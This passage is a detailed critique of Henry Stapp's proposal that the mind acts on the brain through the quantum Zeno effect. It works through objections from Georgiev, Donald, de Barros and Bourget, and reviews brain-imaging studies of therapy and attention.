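In the first simulation, the mind measures 16 times per cycle, for one and a half cycles, which well the electron is in. After each measurement, the computer picks one well at random with probabilities given by the Born rule, and the electron starts again from there. In the run Georgiev shows, the electron stayed in A for 19 intervals, then jumped to B and remained there until the end.

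The formula for A gives a 92.5% chance of finding the electron there after one interval, so the chance that it stays in A for all 24 intervals is about 16%. With ten times as many measurements in the same total time, the chance rises to 83%, so the model shows the expected Zeno effect when there is no decoherence.

Georgiev then adds an environment that acts on the electron at regular intervals τ, the decoherence time. It removes the off-diagonal terms in the energy basis, whose states are superpositions of the three wells. The mind still measures which well the electron is in, and now does so with no gap at all between measurements. Each time the environment acts, the electron moves with these probabilities:

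| Well before | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The electron now jumps at random from well to well, and even continuous measurement fails to keep it in A for longer than about the decoherence time. An electron that starts in A has a 37.5% chance of being there after the environment has acted once, and a 34.4% chance after it has acted twice. The chance approaches one third, as expected for three equally likely wells. (Georgiev's text gives one half for each well, which must be a slip because the three probabilities have to add up to one.)

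Georgiev also calculates the chance that the electron stays in A for 24 decoherence times, which involves 23 transitions, as (1/3)²³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. But the table gives a 3/8 chance of staying in A at each transition, so the result should be (3/8)²³, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 15 times larger but still far too small to help Stapp.

A more serious limitation is that the environment in the simulation acts in sudden jumps, while real collisions take time. A water molecule at body temperature needs about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ seconds to travel a tenth of a nanometre. A mind that asked its question many times during a single collision could in principle suppress the collision's effect. Stapp's theory would then require the mind to ask questions at intervals far shorter than 10⁻¹³ seconds, but even the fastest signals between neurons take a sizeable fraction of a millisecond.

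### Why measurement can't lower the entropy

The von Neumann entropy of a density matrix is

S = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the probabilities on its diagonal when it is written in the basis with no off-diagonal terms. A single definite quantum state, including a superposition, has one eigenvalue of 1, so its entropy is zero. The entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and for two states this maximum is ln 2, or 0.693.

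The particle in the box shows how measurement affects the entropy. It starts in a superposition with a 75% chance of being found on the left and a 25% chance of being found on the right. A person's mind asks which side it is on. Next, the surroundings register whether it is in the equal superposition of left and right, and finally the mind asks its question again. The figures below are averages over all possible answers.

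| Stage | Chance of left | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition at the start | 75% | 0 |
| After the mind's first question | 75% | 0.562 |
| After the surroundings act | 50% | 0.693 |
| After the mind's second question | 50% | 0.693 |

The mind's second question can't restore the 75% chance of left. Repeating it changes nothing, because the density matrix already has no off-diagonal terms.

Georgiev's proof is easy to follow with two states. Reversing the sign of the amplitude for "right" changes the off-diagonal terms from 0.433 to −0.433 and leaves the entropy the same. The average of the original matrix and the reversed one has off-diagonal terms of zero, so it is the matrix that the measurement produces. Because entropy is concave, averaging two matrices with equal entropy can't lower it, so the measurement can't either. For more states, Georgiev repeats the step for each row and column.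 For Stapp's yes-or-no questions, a single sign reversal applied to everything in the "no" part is enough, however many states the brain has.

This answers Stapp's objection that two states are too few, and his objection about collapse also fails. After a definite answer, the particle is in one known state and its entropy is zero again, but the person can't choose which answer to get. Georgiev compares this to a lottery, where a winning ticket makes its owner rich but buying a ticket is a poor way to get rich. To judge how well mental effort works, one has to average over the possible answers, and the Born rule then gives the same density matrix with or without collapse.

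The theorem doesn't by itself rule out a Zeno effect, however, because holding a state in place doesn't require lowering its entropy. A particle that tunnels undisturbed from the left of the symmetrical box to the right keeps an entropy of zero. A hundred checks along the way raise its entropy to about 0.11 but hold it on the left with a probability of 97.6%.

Georgiev concludes that, when decoherence is present, mental effort can only speed up the loss of the intended state, so the mind's best strategy is to make no measurements. This is true in his simulation with decoherence, where the electron's chance of being in A would settle at 37.5% without mental measurement, and measurement lowers it towards 33.3%. But the theorem compares the brain before and after a measurement, not a measured brain with an unmeasured one. If the environment acted only rarely, frequent measurement could hold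 the electron in A much longer than it would otherwise stay. To show that effort is useless in a real brain, Georgiev has to say what the environment registers and how fast.

### The same basis or a different one

If the mind's measurement and the environment's action are in different bases, the environment scrambles the state that the mind is trying to hold, as in the simulation. If they are in the same basis, Georgiev argues that decoherence already produces the Zeno effect and the mind is redundant. He adds that a mind that couldn't choose its basis would have no free will, but this has little force against the version of Stapp's theory in which the brain prepares the question and the mind influences only its timing.

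The simulation tests the case with different bases, but Stapp could reasonably argue that this case doesn't apply to a brain. Collisions mainly register where things are, and a template for action consists largely of the positions of ions and charges. Stapp also describes the coherent states in his model as dynamically robust. The questions in his model can also be coarser than any in the simulation. The surroundings might register an ion's position to within a fraction of a nanometre while the mind asks only whether the ion is inside the neuron, and the answer stays the same as long as the ion remains inside. In Georgiev's simulation, each well is a single state, so the ion can't change state within a well and leave the answer the same.

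A mind that measured in the same basis as the environment might not be redundant. The environment constantly measures a pendulum's position without stopping its swing, and an electron can tunnel even under fast decoherence. Since the environment doesn't freeze these changes, a mind that measured the same quantity more often could, in principle, slow them further.

How much it could slow them depends on the decoherence rate. Without a mind, an electron under fast decoherence crosses between two places of equal energy at the rate Ω²/(2Γ), where Γ is the decoherence rate. If a mind also checks the electron's position at intervals of Δt, the rate becomes

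k = (Ω²/2Γ) × [1 − (1 − exp(−ΓΔt))/(ΓΔt)]

The square bracket is the fraction of the original rate that remains when the mind asks its questions. If Δt is much longer than the decoherence time 1/Γ, the bracket is nearly 1 and the questions barely change the rate. If Δt is much shorter, the bracket is about ΓΔt/2, so halving Δt halves the rate.

The table applies this to an electron that would cross in 10⁻¹² seconds if undisturbed and has a decoherence time of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

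| Time between mental questions (seconds) | Average time before the electron leaves (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No questions | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Georgiev is therefore wrong that measurement in the same basis must be redundant, but Stapp is also wrong that decoherence doesn't weaken the Zeno effect. Stapp's third objection, that the mind needn't slow decoherence, is consistent with the formula, because the mental questions leave Γ unchanged. But the mind must ask them faster than decoherence occurs for them to have much effect, since decoherence ends the quadratic period on which the Zeno effect depends.

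The coarse questions in Stapp's oscillator model occur about every 81 microseconds, an interval about eight billion times as long as 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so they would slow the electron's departure by only about one part in eight billion. Holding a larger pattern would be harder still, because Tegmark estimates that the ions of one neuron decohere in as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The formula assumes that the environment's earlier interactions with the electron don't affect later ones, which is doubtful at the shortest times in the table. A more realistic description would change the numbers, but questions microseconds apart would still be ineffective.

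### States that the environment can't tell apart

Georgiev allows one exception, for states in a decoherence-free subspace. This is a set of quantum states that the environment affects in exactly the same way, so superpositions of them stay intact. For example, if a randomly varying magnetic field acts equally on the spins of two electrons, it gives each "up" spin a phase of +φ and each "down" spin a phase of −φ. In the states up–down and down–up, the two phases cancel, so a superposition of these states survives. A superposition of up–up and down–down loses its coherence because the phases add to +2φ in one state and −2φ in the other.

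The environment would not interfere with the Zeno effect on states inside such a subspace. Georgiev also mentions a method in which physical operations move a state into the subspace to protect it and later restore it. He calls the possibility "admittedly speculative" and says its defenders would need to explain why decoherence spares that part of the brain. They would also need to explain what carries out the operations, since the mind in Stapp's theory can influence only the timing of questions.

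A template made of firing neurons couldn't share a decoherence-free subspace with the alternative patterns, because the ions that cross a neuron's membrane when it fires leave clear traces in their surroundings. A protected state would have to consist of something that leaves fainter traces, such as spins inside a protein, and it would lose its protection when it changed which neurons fired. The mind could then hold the state only until the state began to affect behaviour, but Stapp's template has to last while it moves the arm.

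## Who chooses the measurement, and what counts as one

Even if some part of the brain escaped decoherence, Stapp's theory would still need something to measure the template for action, at the right moments and with the right question. In the 1990 experiment, physicists made the measurements with a carefully tuned laser.

### What does the measuring in a brain?

Donald asks Stapp what biological apparatus in the brain plays the laser's role. If there is one, ordinary physics should describe how it works, and the choice of measurement becomes one more brain process. Otherwise, the mind must act directly on the brain's quantum state. Donald calls such a mind a homunculus, a little man inside the head, and thinks the problem of free will would just arise again for the homunculus. It would also need impossible skill, because the measurements it chooses must match the brain's state to the precision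 of a single wavefunction, and no biological mechanism can control or even repeat a state that exactly above the atomic scale.

Donald prints Stapp's answers in *A Debate with Henry Stapp*. Stapp agrees that no biological mechanism could do the job, and takes this as a reason to add Process 1, which he regards as partly mental. He calls the choice of question "free" only in the sense that no known law of physics specifies it. He adds that people learn by trial and error which efforts produce which results, so they don't need to know about wavefunctions.

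But this kind of learning works only if the same effort produces the same question each time. Donald says biology can't supply that repeatability, so Stapp has to assume the mind already has it before any learning begins. Coarser questions would need less precision, but they do little to hold a template in place.

Donald also wants a rule that says which question a given brain state leads to. Stapp suggests that, among the questions that correspond to a possible new piece of knowledge, the brain offers the one most likely to get a yes. In symbols, this is the projection P with the largest value of

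Tr(PS)/Tr(S)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The person then only has to consent.

The rule depends almost entirely on which questions are allowed. For the particle in the box, "Is it on the left?" has a 75% chance of a yes, but "Is it in the superposition 0.866|L⟩ + 0.5|R⟩?" has a 100% chance, because that is the state it is in. Without a restricted list, the rule would always select a question whose answer provides no new information. Donald replies that he doesn't know how to define the list, and Stapp answers that each possible conscious thought goes with a functional pattern of brain activity. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't yet specify any particular P.

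Donald then imagines listening to a Geiger counter that, at any given moment, is much more likely to be silent than to click. He asks what happens if he chooses, as hard as he can, not to hear a click. Stapp replies that the important choice was to set up the counter, which sorts the possible outcomes into distinct bins. Nature then selects a bin by the Born rule, regardless of who is checking. The order of the questions doesn't matter either. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Someone who asks about the 9% outcome first gets a yes in 9 of every 100 cases. If they ask about the 90% outcome next, they get a yes in 90 of the remaining 91, so it still occurs 90% of the time.

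Donald points out that this works only if the state doesn't change between questions. If it does, the order and timing of the questions can affect the result, as the Zeno effect requires. Stapp therefore needs to explain why timing matters greatly for the template but not for the Geiger counter. Von Neumann's movable boundary doesn't help, because a Zeno effect depends on when and how often measurements happen, and the freedom to move the boundary doesn't determine either.

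A mind that could choose measurements freely would also be too powerful. With the right sequence of measurements, it could steer a system to almost any result. Donald asks why such a mind couldn't direct electrons in a laboratory, or prey in the ocean. In the debate he adds that Process 1 can change the energy of the system it acts on, as Stapp accepts, and that an animal might then have evolved to use it to regulate the temperature of its brain. Stapp responds by severely limiting the will. He says it can only increase the density of attention to ideas that are already actual, and that its effect on average energy could be practically undetectable. These limits rule out the absurd cases, but they don't follow from quantum theory, so Stapp has to add them as extra assumptions.

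### De Barros's circle

Stapp later proposed that the mind could use rapid measurement to steer an oscillation in the brain as well as to hold it. De Barros works through this version. The oscillation starts in a coherent state of size α, and the mind asks whether its size is α + Δ, a little larger. Coherent states of nearly equal size overlap, so the chance of a yes is about 1 − Δ². The mind next asks about α + 2Δ, and so on. After N steps, the chance that every answer was yes is about

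(1 − Δ²)ᴺ ≈ 1 − NΔ²

as long as NΔ² is small. To increase the size by 10 units, the mind could take 1,000 steps of 0.01, with a 90% chance of success. With 10,000 steps of 0.001 the chance is 99%. A single jump of 10 units would almost never succeed.

Stapp applied this to the magnetic field of a minicolumn, a narrow column of neurons in the cortex. The field is so weak that α is only about 10, which makes a quantum description reasonable. De Barros objects that the electric field involved has roughly a billion times as much energy and behaves almost classically. If the mind made the magnetic oscillation ten times larger, its energy would rise a hundredfold but still be only about a ten-millionth of the electric field's. Stapp would have to show that such a change could affect what neurons do.

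De Barros considers his other objection more important. It has five steps.

1. To enlarge the oscillation, the mind must measure whether its size is α + Δ, then whether it is α + 2Δ, and so on.
2. Each of these measurements needs a physically different apparatus, because the apparatus determines the pointer basis.
3. In von Neumann's theory, the mind collapses the state of an apparatus that is already there. It doesn't build or adjust one.
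4. To select the next measurement, the mind would therefore have to rearrange matter.
5. So the explanation of how mind affects matter assumes that mind affects matter.

Stapp could reject the second step and say that Process 1 lets a mind measure a brain without any apparatus. This avoids the circularity, but it makes the mind's power over matter a basic assumption. The Zeno effect then describes only how the mind uses that power.

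De Barros credits a different solution to Kathryn Laskey, who has worked with Stapp. Suppose the brain itself contains an apparatus whose question changes in a regular cycle. At time t, it tests whether the size of the oscillation is

α + γ sin(ωt)

The mind chooses only whether and when to observe. If it observes continuously for the first quarter of a cycle, the oscillation follows the question up to α + γ. Observing for the third quarter brings the oscillation down to α − γ, and not observing leaves it unchanged. The brain does everything that requires machinery. De Barros notes that experimenters could in principle look for the cycle.

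This removes the circularity, but it conflicts with the trapped-ion experiment, where the transition slowed although nobody looked at the ions between laser pulses. If Laskey's apparatus interacts with the oscillation and leaves a record, it should drag the oscillation round the cycle whether or not the mind observes. If the interaction begins only when the mind decides to look, the mind is switching on the apparatus, and the explanation is circular again.

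### Keeping to a task

Suppose a teacher is marking exam papers when her phone buzzes. She wants to carry on marking. According to Stapp, her brain drifts between two templates, one for marking and one for picking up the phone. Effort can hold a template in place only after it has appeared.

Bourget argues that she would often fail. He takes Stapp to mean that a person exerts her will by waiting for the answer she wants and then holding on to it. From Benjamin Libet's experiments on simple movements, he estimates that a person has about 100 milliseconds (ms) between becoming aware of an urge to act and being committed to the action. Each question must be a conscious event, since otherwise she wouldn't know the answer, and people can distinguish two simple events only if they are at least 20 to 50 ms apart. The teacher therefore gets between two and five chances. If each chance has a 50% probability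 of giving "carry on marking", she will never get that answer in 25% of cases with two chances and in 3% with five. If the phone buzzes 40 times in an afternoon, she will pick it up against her will between one and ten times on average.

The calculation doesn't include temptation, so the fact that people give in to buzzing phones doesn't make its failure rate plausible. Bourget's own example is lifting a little finger, with no reason for or against. The failure rate is the same, yet healthy people who decide to lift a finger don't fail to do so one time in 30. He thinks even 3% is too low, because complex conscious states probably last at least 100 ms. She would then get only one chance, and her actions would be random.

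Bourget also says that the brain would have to behave very oddly for questions asked every 20 ms to hold a template in place when questions asked every 50 ms give random answers. The formula for the particle in the box confirms this. Suppose the teacher's brain drifts in the same way, without decoherence, and has an even chance of changing templates in 50 ms.

| Time between questions | Chance that a wrong template lasts for 100 ms | Chance that the right template lasts for a second |
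|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 25% | one in a million |
| 20 ms | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 ms | 98% | 78% |

Asking questions slowly helps her find the right template, but once she has found it, asking faster helps her keep it. If she asked every 20 ms, she would almost certainly lose the right template within a second. Asking every millisecond would hold it much better, but only if she sped up after finding it.

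Stapp replied to Bourget in the same issue of the journal with *Quantum leaps in the philosophy of mind* (2004). He sets out to answer each objection and defends his view that a psychophysical process, the choice of the experiment, must supplement the Schrödinger equation. In his debate with Donald, he limits the will's power, saying that the Zeno effect "merely hangs onto what has already been chosen" and doesn't affect the first choice. He also suggests that the events occur on a scale of perhaps a millisecond, much faster than Bourget allows.

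On this account the will doesn't search for the template it wants, so Bourget's picture of repeated chances is wrong. But if the teacher already wants to carry on marking and gets only one chance, she still fails half the time. Stapp could say instead that her wish to carry on arises only when that template comes up, and that weakness of will is a failure to make enough effort afterwards. This fits the experience of drifting away from a dull task better than Bourget's version. But then chance and her brain determine what she wants to do, and her will affects only how long she keeps doing it.

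Bourget finds another conflict, between Stapp's account of the unity of consciousness and his account of conscious will. Stapp says that sights, sounds and thoughts belong to a single experience because one collapse acts across a large part of the brain at once. This explanation works only if the content of an experience corresponds to the brain state that the collapse produces. Intentions are experiences, so they must correspond to brain states as well. But Stapp also says that intentions control the timing of Process 1. If so, someone who knew the brain states could in principle predict the timing without mentioning the mind, and conscious will would be superfluous, which was Stapp's complaint about classical physics.

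An interactionist can fairly reply that a perfect correlation between brain states and intentions doesn't prove that the intentions do nothing, any more than a perfect barometer proves that air pressure does nothing. But Stapp wanted a theory in which physics leaves a gap that the mind fills. To keep the gap, he would have to say that some difference in effort has no counterpart in the brain, even though people can feel how hard they are trying. His account of the unity of consciousness would then be incomplete.

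### Could consciousness ever begin?

Measurement that is too frequent causes a different problem. Chalmers and McQueen consider theories in which consciousness can never be in a superposition, so a brain collapses as soon as it begins to combine a conscious state with an unconscious one. This has the same effect as constant measurement. If a system starts unconscious, its amplitude for being conscious has to build up gradually from zero, but each collapse returns it to zero. On such theories, consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it, and nobody could wake from a dreamless sleep.

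They avoid this problem by letting conscious states enter superpositions that don't last. They adapt a theory in which collapse is a gradual random process, and make its rate depend on how much the superposed states differ in consciousness. To measure that difference, they use integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a particular kind of causal organisation.

The formula for an electron under fast decoherence shows why a finite rate helps. Suppose an undisturbed system would go from unconscious to conscious in one second. If collapse removes the off-diagonal terms at a rate of 1,000 per second, the average wait is about three and a half minutes. At a million per second, the wait is a little over two days, and the system stays unconscious forever only if the rate is infinite. These times are only illustrative, because real brains don't wake up by a single transition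 of this kind. The drawback of a finite rate is that a person may briefly be in a superposition of two experiences, and it is hard to say what that would be like.

Stapp's model avoids the strict form of the problem because his questions come one at a time, with ordinary evolution between them. They also concern templates for action, so they don't necessarily interfere with waking up. But Donald suspects that if a question arises whenever the brain could gain some knowledge, there would be enough questions to produce a Zeno effect that nobody observes. Stapp needs questions frequent enough to hold a template but not so frequent, or so general, that a person can't move on to the next thought.

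If only a conscious agent can ask a question, and every conscious experience is the answer to one, Stapp's model leaves unclear who asks the first question in an unconscious brain. In the debate, Stapp describes the underlying reality as "essentially experiential", so he might say that something mental was there all along. He would then have to explain what questions it asks when no brain is involved.

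### Interpretations without collapse, or without observers

All the main interpretations of quantum theory allow a Zeno effect. Stapp's proposal also requires that physics does not determine when measurements occur, and few interpretations meet that requirement.

| Interpretation | What happens at a measurement | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Wigner's early view | A conscious observer collapses the state | Possibly the mind |
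| Heisenberg's view, as Stapp first used it | A measuring device collapses the state | The device |
| Spontaneous collapse | The state collapses at random, with or without observers | A new physical law |
| Many worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch | The Schrödinger equation |
| Bohm's theory | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave that never collapses guides them | The equations for the wave and the particles |

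According to Bourget, Stapp followed Heisenberg in 1993 in holding that any measuring device can collapse a state, but gave up this view in 1999. If the view is right, a single neuron can presumably collapse a state too, and the brain would never build up the large superpositions that the mind is supposed to act on. Theories of spontaneous collapse have the same consequence, since collapse begins on an even smaller scale. Wigner's early view suits Stapp's account of the will best, but it leaves everything outside the reach of a conscious brain in a superposition, and Wigner later wanted "a less solipsistic theory".

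Bourget thinks that Stapp's account of the will could also work without collapse, if "branching" replaced "collapse". The mathematics of the Zeno effect carries over. But in a many-worlds theory the Schrödinger equation governs everything, including the processes that make one person try harder than another, so the mind has no separate influence on the rate. The unwanted answers also still occur. If the first question has a 25% chance of a yes, branches with a total weight of 75% contain a version of the person who doesn't reach for the cup.

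De Barros uses this kind of theory to argue against Stapp's starting point. He says von Neumann extended the quantum description to the mind because there was no clear boundary between quantum and classical objects. Decoherence now explains why large objects look classical, so the original reason for giving the mind its own dynamics is much weaker. An Everett-style theory, in which the mind experiences one of the alternatives that decoherence picks out, needs no such dynamics. De Barros accepts that decoherence doesn't refute von Neumann. In his own alternative, which doesn't depend on many worlds, he suggests that people's decisions, which vary with context, may be neither deterministic nor fully described by ordinary probabilities, and that neural oscillators obeying classical physics could produce them.

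Stapp's main objection to many worlds is that smooth evolution under the Schrödinger equation can't produce distinct experiences. In the debate with Donald, he imagines a measuring device on a turntable and an experimenter whose brain leaves every angle equally likely. Any exact angle has a probability of zero, and people don't perceive exact angles. If each experience corresponds to a small range of angles instead, there are infinitely many overlapping ranges, and the equation doesn't determine which of them count as separate experiences.

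This is a real difficulty, but Process 1 doesn't solve it. Someone could divide the circle into 360 one-degree ranges, each with probability 1/360, but a division that started half a degree further on would be equally good. Stapp says Process 1 selects a division, but he has no rule for which one. Donald makes the same complaint about orthodox theory in general. His alternative is a many-minds theory, in which laws about the structure of observers determine which experiences are possible. Stapp counts 44 technical hypotheses in it and takes this as a sign that the whole approach is wrong. Donald admits the theory is complex and partly speculative, but argues that it could greatly reduce the information needed to specify how the universe began.

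Donald and Stapp also disagree about what remains of choice. Donald believes that physical laws fix all future possibilities and their probabilities. He says that when he goes shopping, he doesn't know what he will buy and finds out by choosing. He also thinks it reasonable to suppose that some hidden variable makes brains deterministic, as in Bohm's theory, where the exact positions of the particles determine every outcome. Stapp asks in reply whether the hidden variable might be mental. A mental hidden variable would raise the same dilemma over the Born rule as Beck and Eccles's intentions do.

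## The evidence offered from attention, brain imaging and therapy

Eccles and Stapp both cited experiments as evidence that the mind acts on the brain. Most of these experiments scanned the brains of people who were thinking, controlling their emotions or having psychotherapy, and the rest were psychological tests of how much a person can do at once. None of them recorded a quantum event.

### Blood flow during silent thought

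Eccles relied on studies that Per Roland and his colleagues published between 1980 and 1985. They injected radioactive xenon into an artery that supplies one side of the brain, and 254 detectors beside the head measured how quickly the blood carried it away. Active regions of cortex receive more blood, so the xenon clears from them faster. Each measurement took about 45 seconds and could not resolve anything smaller than about a centimetre.

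In one study, eight people concentrated on a finger where they expected a barely detectable touch. No touch came during the recording, but blood flow rose in the area of cortex that registers touch on the fingers and in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In another study, Roland's group measured blood flow in the left hemisphere of six people and the right hemisphere of five. With their eyes and ears closed, people lay still and either counted down from 50 in threes, mentally ran through every second word of a Danish nonsense rhyme, or imagined walking through the streets from their front door. All three tasks raised blood flow in some of the same frontal areas. Subtraction also raised it by 15% to 20% in the angular gyrus, where damage on both sides can leave people unable to calculate, and the imagined walk raised it in visual areas.

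A third study used a complicated sequence of finger taps. When people performed it, blood flow rose in the cortical areas for movement and touch and in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. When they only imagined it, and electrodes confirmed that their muscles were still, blood flow rose only in the supplementary motor area.

Eccles took these results as evidence against the identity theory, on which thoughts are brain processes. He drew that theory as a diagram in which neurons receive signals only from other neurons, and argued that the scans required an extra arrow from mental events to neurons. But if silent subtraction is a brain process, the scans are what one would expect. A 45-second measurement can't show that a thought came before the activity. The activity also had a physical source. The participants had learned the tasks beforehand, so their brains had stored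 the instructions, and frontal control regions could use them to direct activity elsewhere. Eccles accepted that thinking might activate a few frontal areas, which then excite the rest.

His hypothesis about release probability doesn't predict which areas would become active or by how much, so a quite different map would have been equally consistent with it.

### Therapy for obsessions and phobias

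Jeffrey Schwartz, a psychiatrist who wrote the 2005 paper with Stapp, had studied obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts. His patients learned to reinterpret an urge and turn their attention to something else. According to Discover's *The Chemistry of Obsession*, his team examined 18 patients aged 25 to 51 with positron emission tomography (PET), which can show how much sugar each part of the brain uses. In patients who responded to therapy, sugar use fell in the caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure involved in habits. Schwartz, Stoessel and colleagues (1996) present this as a replication and extension of earlier findings in *The Systematic Changes in Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate*.

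The group was small, and comparing patients who improved with patients who didn't can't show whether the change in the caudate caused the improvement or resulted from it. Health Imaging's *FDG-PET scans used to assess OCD patients* describes a later PET study that scanned 10 patients before and after four weeks of daily therapy, and 12 healthy people twice. The healthy group helps rule out changes from getting used to the scanner, but not recovery that would have happened without therapy.

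*Change the mind and you change the brain* (Paquette and colleagues, 2003) was the first brain-imaging study of therapy for spider phobia. According to the systematic review *Does Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Change the Brain?*, Paquette's team scanned 12 women with the phobia before and after cognitive behavioural therapy, which combines new ways of thinking about a fear with practice in facing it. Schwartz and colleagues report that activity changed in part of the prefrontal cortex and in the parahippocampal gyrus, a region involved in memory, and that these changes were related to how much the women still feared spiders.

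Later researchers improved on this design by randomly assigning patients to therapy or a waiting list, so that a difference between the groups after treatment is evidence that the therapy changed the brain. *Effects of cognitive-behavioral therapy on brain activation in specific phobia* (2006) randomly assigned 28 people who feared spiders. *Symptom provocation and reduction in patients suffering from spider phobia* randomly assigned 26 women and tested a single session of therapy.

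Ordinary neuroscience explains such changes as learning. Moreau, Hansen and Bogdan (2025), in *A systematic review of structural neuroimaging markers of psychotherapeutic and pharmacological treatment*, describe the most effective psychotherapy for OCD as a form of extinction learning. The patient repeatedly faces a feared situation without carrying out the compulsion, and learns that the expected harm doesn't follow. This takes effort, but it also involves conversations, sights and practice, all of which change synapses physically.

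### How the therapy findings have held up

*Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Ren, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 studies of 443 patients with anxiety or depression, including the 12 women with spider phobia. For anxiety, activity after therapy fell in the caudate and rose in several frontal areas. *Prefrontal-limbic circuit modulation in anxiety disorders* (Qiu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 studies of 561 patients who received therapy or medication. After therapy, activity fell in the caudate and three frontal areas and did not rise anywhere, although the spider-phobia studies taken separately showed only increases.

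The two analyses therefore agree about the caudate, which also changed in Schwartz's OCD patients, but not about the frontal cortex. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyses share several researchers and many studies. Both also used a lenient statistical threshold. If a map contains 100,000 independent points and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 100 points will be false positives. A minimum cluster size removes many of these, but Qiu and colleagues still call their results exploratory. Their spider-phobia group also includes a study that used a public-speaking task, which looks like a misclassification.

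Neither analysis covers OCD. Moreau and colleagues cover it, but they looked at brain structure rather than activity. The 20 studies they found averaged 29 patients each and had inconsistent results. *Psychotherapy and inhibitory control*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 15 studies, 14 of them randomised, describes its findings in the prefrontal and cingulate cortex as promising but says it is still unclear whether such changes predict lasting improvement.

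Psychotherapy seems to change brain activity, though the exact pattern is uncertain. This uncertainty doesn't help the quantum account, because Stapp can explain either result. He can attribute a rise in frontal activity to the effort of holding a template in place, and a fall to a recovered patient needing less effort. Qiu and colleagues suggest much the same about effortful control without using quantum theory.

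### Reinterpreting a disturbing picture

Schwartz and colleagues apply their theory in most detail to an experiment that Kevin Ochsner and his colleagues published in 2002. Fifteen women looked at disturbing pictures while their brains were scanned. For some pictures they had to notice their feelings without changing them, and for others, reinterpret the scene so that it no longer upset them. Reinterpretation increased prefrontal activity and reduced activity in the amygdala, which helps detect threats. Schwartz and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by their co-author Mario Beauregard, in which ten men tried to suppress their arousal while watching erotic films.

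According to the quantum account, the effort to reinterpret keeps the "reappraise" template in place through the Zeno effect, and the persisting template suppresses the emotional response.

The ordinary explanation also involves holding something in place, in this case the instruction. It reaches the brain as sound or text, and the prefrontal control network keeps it active while other regions work out a different meaning for the picture. Neurons can maintain such activity for seconds by repeatedly exciting one another. The new interpretation is less threatening, so the amygdala responds less. Many details are uncertain, but no step requires a new kind of cause.

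Schwartz and colleagues claim that effort can produce "important departures from the classic statistical predictions". To detect such a departure, researchers would need to know what classical physics predicts for the same brain under the same instruction. Ochsner's group compared two instructions and had no such prediction to test.

### Pashler's bottleneck

In *The Psychology of Attention* (1998), the psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed experiments on doing two things at once. People can identify several sights and sounds in parallel, but they choose responses one at a time. In one experiment, people took an intelligence test while using a foot to respond to high and low tones, and their scores fell from an adult level to that of an eight-year-old. Retrieving long-term memories is subject to the same limit, but holding a few items in short-term memory isn't.

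Stapp identifies the queue with the single sequence of Process 1 events. He argues that a classical brain could easily have handled spoken and manual responses along separate routes. He suggests that his theory also explains why hard mental work reduces the force a person's muscles can exert, since both tasks would draw on the same supply of events.

But a queue needs only one shared mechanism that handles one choice at a time, and an ordinary computer program can reproduce its effects. Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 150 and moving takes 100, so that one response takes 350 milliseconds. If a second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, the brain has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but the choosing mechanism is busy until 250. The second response therefore takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. If the second signal is dim and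 takes an extra 50 milliseconds to perceive, the response is no later, because the brain still perceives the signal before the choosing mechanism is free.

The quantum account doesn't predict the bottleneck on its own either. Schwartz and colleagues build it in by assuming that a person can produce only so many effortful events per second. They also point out that the bottleneck persists in patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and suggest that Process 1 acts on the whole brain at once. But the operation leaves deeper connections intact, and the hemispheres still share a brainstem.

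Pashler reports that rewards often increase both effort and performance, whereas speeding up a task often increases the feeling of effort without affecting performance. Schwartz and colleagues say that both results agree with their theory. They may be right, since a faster task could use up the extra effort. But without an independent count of Process 1 events, almost any relation between effort and performance could be made to fit the theory.

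### From effort to a nonphysical cause

The table separates three claims that these studies might seem to support.

| Claim | Evidence from the studies |
|---|---|
| Mental effort accompanies changes in the brain | Blood flow rises during silent subtraction |
| Effort, described in psychological terms, predicts changes in the brain | Instructions to reinterpret a picture are followed by lower amygdala activity |
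| A nonphysical cause acts on the brain through quantum events | None |

The studies can't support the claim of a nonphysical cause because every mental difference in them came with a physical one. People who reinterpreted a picture had received a different instruction, and patients who had therapy had different experiences from those on a waiting list. A psychological description can be the best way to predict what follows even if it doesn't identify a separate kind of cause. Similarly, an economist can predict that higher petrol prices will reduce traffic without mentioning atoms, but that doesn't mean prices act on cars through quantum events.

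Schwartz and colleagues reply that classical physics can't explain how an instruction becomes a feeling of understanding, or how that feeling becomes effort. This is a serious philosophical problem, but it doesn't depend on the brain-imaging evidence. They also warn that therapy may fail if patients believe their effort is an illusion, but a materialist who thinks effort is a brain process needn't tell patients that it is an illusion.

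### An experiment that could tell the difference

To test Beck and Eccles's proposal, researchers would have to send the same impulse to a single identified synapse on every trial and record whether it released transmitter. On each trial, a random signal would tell a person either to intend a finger movement or to rest. If the probability of release differed between the two conditions while everything physical stayed the same, that would be the breach of physical law that the proposal implies.

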